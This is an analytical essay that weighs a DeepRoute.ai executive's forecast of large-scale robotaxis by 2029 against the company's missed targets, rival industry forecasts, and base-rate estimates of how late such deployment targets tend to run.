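The company set the December 2022 target just after Argo AI had closed, when investors doubted that self-driving companies would ever make money. Nianqiu Liu, then a vice president, argued in *Ride through the tide with a closer mass production target* (2022) that the way to survive this period was to put the technology into ordinary cars, at $3,000 a set, and said DeepRoute.ai was working with a prominent carmaker. Cars with its system went on sale in 2024, but they need a driver, whereas the company had presented the product as a Level 4 system that could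 also handle Level 2 functions.

DeepRoute.ai made its two promises of October 2025 in the same announcement, *DeepRoute.ai to Launch Robotaxi Operations Using Consumer-Grade Production Vehicles*. Internet Info Agency (2026) put the number of equipped cars at 200,000 on 12 January, so the company was right about a business it knew well, though it misjudged a robotaxi launch only two months away. The delay may have been short, since the service had started by the time of Liu's talk, but a company that makes such an error has probably not mastered the permits and partnerships that a launch requires.

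DeepRoute.ai will almost certainly miss its million-car target. It added about 300,000 cars between late April and the start of December, or roughly 42,000 a month. At that pace it would finish the year with about 640,000 and pass a million in September 2027. The company's release, *DeepRoute.ai CEO Maxwell Zhou*, gives the target as a total of one million, but Internet Info Agency's *DeepRoute.ai* (2026) reported that the company expected to *add* a million to the 300,000 it already had, which would make the shortfall larger.

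A missed sales target is weak evidence about the quality of the software. Results on the intervention target would be better evidence, but the company seems to have published no figure since April. A company preparing to sell shares would have good reason to announce that it had reached 1,000 km, so the lack of an announcement is a mildly bad sign. However, the year isn't over, and the company may be saving the result for its prospectus.

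The change of mind about maps is more directly relevant to Liu's forecast. In June 2022 Maxwell Zhou, the chief executive, said that mass-producing Level 4 cars required high-definition maps, as well as sensors and chips that met the car industry's standards. The company's summary of the speech, *@Guangdong-HongKong-Macau Greater Bay Area International Auto Show* (2022), explains that for safety the maps had to be accurate to the lane over vast areas and continuously updated. The system Zhou described also had two to five lidars.

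Little more than three years later, DeepRoute.ai was advertising that doing without such maps saved licence fees and upkeep, and Liu now calls lidar "optional". End-to-end models were a good reason to change the design. But in 2022 the company was also sure that it knew what large-scale driverless cars would need, and it replaced part of that answer within about three years, the same period Liu's forecast covers. His statement that "the overall approach is feasible" should therefore be treated with caution.

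### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters who seem to disagree about the date are often forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What would count as success | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell Zhou, DeepRoute.ai (April 2026) | "Truly safe" advanced driving systems | April 2028 to April 2029 |
| Sebastian Thrun, founder of Google's self-driving project (November 2025) | Large-scale deployment in defined zones | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
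| Industry experts surveyed by McKinsey (2025) | Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2030 |
| Tony Han, WeRide (October 2025) | Every major city willing to adopt driverless vehicles | Late 2030 |
| James Peng, Pony.ai (September 2026) | Robotaxis a common sight on the world's streets | September 2031 |
| World Economic Forum (2025) | Robotaxis in large numbers in 40 to 80 cities | 2035 |
| Tony Han, WeRide (October 2025) | Level 5 cars as good as the best human drivers | Late 2035 |

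Zhou's forecast is the earliest. It is also the hardest to check, because he did not define "truly safe" or the driver's role. Like Liu, he has an interest in a successful share sale.

Peng has more driverless experience than anyone at DeepRoute.ai and just as strong a motive for optimism, since Pony.ai is a listed company that still loses money. He agrees with Liu that the technical problem is largely solved, as Tsui reported from a forum in Macau, but he allows five years rather than three. His standard is probably higher, because he expects people in many countries to hail a robotaxi "just like a normal taxi". Even so, his date deserves more weight, because he heads a company with more than 2,700 robotaxis, while the earlier date comes from a vice president of a company that hasn't published a fleet size.

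In *WeRide CEO says autonomous driving can’t guarantee 100% safety*, Rogelberg (2025) reports two forecasts that Han made at a conference in Riyadh the month before WeRide listed in Hong Kong. Han expects every major city to be willing to adopt the technology within five years, and he expects Level 5 cars within ten. A Level 5 car isn't limited to a set operating area, which is far more than a robotaxi fleet needs. Han's ten-year forecast therefore doesn't contradict Liu's three-year one, but it suggests that a private car able to go anywhere is much further off than a city service.

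WeRide's record in Singapore is another reason to be cautious about claims that the technology is "mature". In July 2025 Kerry Xu, its general manager there, told another Fortune conference that the technology was "clearly mature enough to scale" and that the remaining work lay with regulators and the public, Austin reported. More than a year later, WeRide's robotaxis in Singapore still had an operator in every car.

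Thrun no longer runs a robotaxi company, so he has less to gain than the others, though his reputation rests partly on Waymo. According to zhangxinyue, he expected widespread changes in people's habits to take longer than the three to five years he gave for defined zones. He also said it would be a "disruptive milestone" if Tesla could run a commercial service in Austin with cameras alone and no safety drivers. Tesla began giving some passengers such rides about two months later, which favours the optimists.

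McKinsey surveys industry leaders every two years. In 2023 they expected robotaxis at large scale by 2030, and their dates had slipped by two to three years on average since 2021, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, on the 2025 survey, also gives 2030 but lists the earlier answer as 2029, so the robotaxi date slipped by one year or not at all, an improvement on the previous two years. But if the expected date kept slipping by one year every two years, robotaxis would reach large scale only in 2035.

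The same experts now expect the first urban pilots of Level 4 private cars in 2032, two years later than they expected in 2023. For the mass market in 2035, 49 percent thought it would centre on Level 2+ and only 39 percent on Level 3 or higher. Their doubts about private cars are more convincing because they work in the industry and would mostly benefit from faster progress.

The World Economic Forum (2025) is the most cautious about robotaxis. It expects "large numbers" of them in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, and it expects Europe to stay with small, controlled pilots until at least 2030. At 2,000 per city, the total would be 80,000 to 160,000, about what the fleet reading of Liu's forecast requires, but six years later. But "large numbers" might mean far more than 2,000 per city, in which case the world would pass 100,000 robotaxis well before 2035.

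A BCG study, separate from the one based on test rides, explains why growth may be gradual even though the technology has passed important thresholds. It estimates that entering a city takes up to two years and costs roughly $15 million to $30 million, so entering fifty would cost one operator $750 million to $1.5 billion. A company that needs the full two years would have to start work on a city by the end of 2027 to offer service there by Liu's deadline. Some of the experts BCG cites expect millions of robotaxis, but not until the late 2030s.

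The investment bank Goldman Sachs projects that commercial robotaxis in the United States will increase from about 1,500 to 35,000, according to Rogelberg. The article dates this to "2023", evidently a misprint for 2030. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox together have about 6,300 vehicles, counting Tesla's registrations, so their combined fleet would need to grow by only about 50% a year to reach 35,000. But if the United States has fewer than 35,000 at the end of 2029, the rest of the world must supply more than 65,000 to reach the 100,000 that the fleet reading requires.

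Goldman Sachs expects most of the growth to be in China. According to China Daily, the bank estimates that the Chinese robotaxi market will grow from $54 million in 2025 to $47 billion in 2035, which would mean almost doubling every year. It expects annual revenue per car in the largest cities to reach $31,000 by then. At that rate, a $47 billion market would require about 1.5 million cars. Goldman helps companies sell shares, which gives it a reason to favor high projections, and its estimate for China's fleet in 2026 already looks much too high.

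### Is McKinsey really a decade behind Liu?

Ang contrasts Liu's forecast with a projection from McKinsey, which thinks driverless cars could be as ordinary as a fridge or a washing machine by 2040, and describes Liu's date as more than a decade earlier. The comparison makes Liu's forecast seem far bolder than it is, because the two forecasts concern different stages of adoption.

The projection comes from a recent edition of McKinsey's online series The Next Normal, which includes McKinsey's *The view to 2040 and beyond*. The edition dates from the start of 2026 at the latest. InfrastructureNews' *Buckle up, relax and and enjoy the ride* (2026) covered it on 2 February, and McKinsey's *Beyond CES 2026*, a reading list that followed the January electronics show in Las Vegas, includes it. The edition's authors knew about the driverless services in San Francisco and Shenzhen.

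In McKinsey's *Beyond the wheel*, two partners describe a future in which driverless cars are close to universal. Philipp Kampshoff expects that by "2040 or '50" buyers will take Level 4 automation for granted in any new car, like the shower in a hotel room. Mingyu Guan imagines that in ten to fifteen years nobody will need a driving licence. By contrast, a hundred thousand robotaxis would be fewer than one in ten thousand of the world's cars.

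Even the end of 2040 is an ambitious date for half of American vehicles to be Level 4. Americans own about 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so every new one would have to be Level 4 from about the beginning of 2032. That is when the experts in McKinsey's survey expect the first urban pilots of such private cars. In 2017 Prateek Bansal and Kara Kockelman, transport researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated that between 25 and 87 percent of privately owned American vehicles would be Level 4 in 2045. The low figure assumed that the technology's price fell by 5 percent a year and the amount people would pay for it stayed the same. The high figure assumed that the price fell by 10 percent a year and the amount people would pay rose by 10 percent a year.

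McKinsey's date has also not changed in eleven years, which is unusual in this field, though nobody can yet say whether it is right. According to The Register, its analysts thought in 2015 that wide adoption would not come before 2040. Slate (2015) took the same report to mean that cars would be fully autonomous *by* 2040.

The 2025 survey is a fairer comparison. Its experts expect robotaxis at large scale in 2030, and Liu's three years end in December 2029. His forecast is a few weeks to a year earlier than theirs, depending on which part of 2030 they had in mind.

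### How much should the old failures count?

Suppose we knew nothing about Liu's forecast except that it resembles the 18 in Brooks's chart. A standard rule for estimating a chance from a short record, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, is

chance of success = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2)

With no successes in 18 attempts, the rule gives a 1 in 20 chance. But it assumes the attempts are independent, and these weren't, because the executives were all relying on the same unfinished technology at about the same time. A single obstacle could make all their forecasts wrong. If the 18 forecasts count as only three independent attempts, the chance rises to 1 in 5.

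The 2017 forecasts also resemble today's only partly, because the executives were predicting a kind of service that didn't exist yet. A forecaster in 2026 can start from about 13,000 robotaxis, most of them probably without an operator, and estimate how fast their number will grow. Recent growth targets are a better guide to that than the 2017 forecasts.

| Target | Forecast | Actual | Share achieved |
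|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, robotaxis at the end of 2025 | 1,000 | About 1,160 | 116% |
| DeepRoute.ai, equipped cars in 2026 | 1,000,000 | Over 600,000 (2 Dec) | 60% |
| Waymo, vehicles at the end of 2026 | 8,000 | 4,488 (19 Nov) | 56% |
| Goldman Sachs, robotaxis in China in 2026 | 14,000 | About 6,000 at three main operators | 43% |
| Baidu, cities by 2025 | 65 | 22 | 34% |
| Tesla, robotaxis in Austin at the end of 2025 | 500 | 60 planned in November | 12% |

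The middle of this range is about half. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, and DeepRoute.ai's cars need drivers. But the pattern differs from the one in Brooks's chart, since these forecasters mostly predicted the direction correctly but got the quantity wrong.

When a fleet is growing steadily, a shortfall in numbers amounts to a delay:

delay in years = log(forecast ÷ actual) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

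A fleet that doubles every year and has reached half its target by the deadline is one year late. A fleet growing 1.5-fold a year, as Waymo's recently has, would be 1.7 years late with the same shortfall. Tesla missed its Austin target by a large percentage, but it probably reached 500 cars there less than a year late. This assumes that most of the more than 1,500 cars it had registered in Texas by mid-November 2026 were in Austin and in use.

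Growth can also slow down. Brooks points to SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, which he considers a very high rate for any complex technology to sustain. At that rate, ten thousand driverless cars would become about 26,000 by the end of 2029. Car factories can multiply their output much more easily than rocket companies can, and robotaxi fleets have recently grown far faster than 38 percent a year, though from a small base and for only about two years. Brooks argues that people often confuse the speed of research with how fast companies can deploy a technology, and Waymo's 20,000 Jaguars are a good example.

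The record of older forecasts still applies almost fully to private cars. No carmaker sells large numbers of cars that can drive without a human responsible for the driving. Anyone who forecasts hundreds of thousands of sales a year by 2029 is therefore in much the same position as Ford in 2016, with promising prototypes but no experience of the product on the road.
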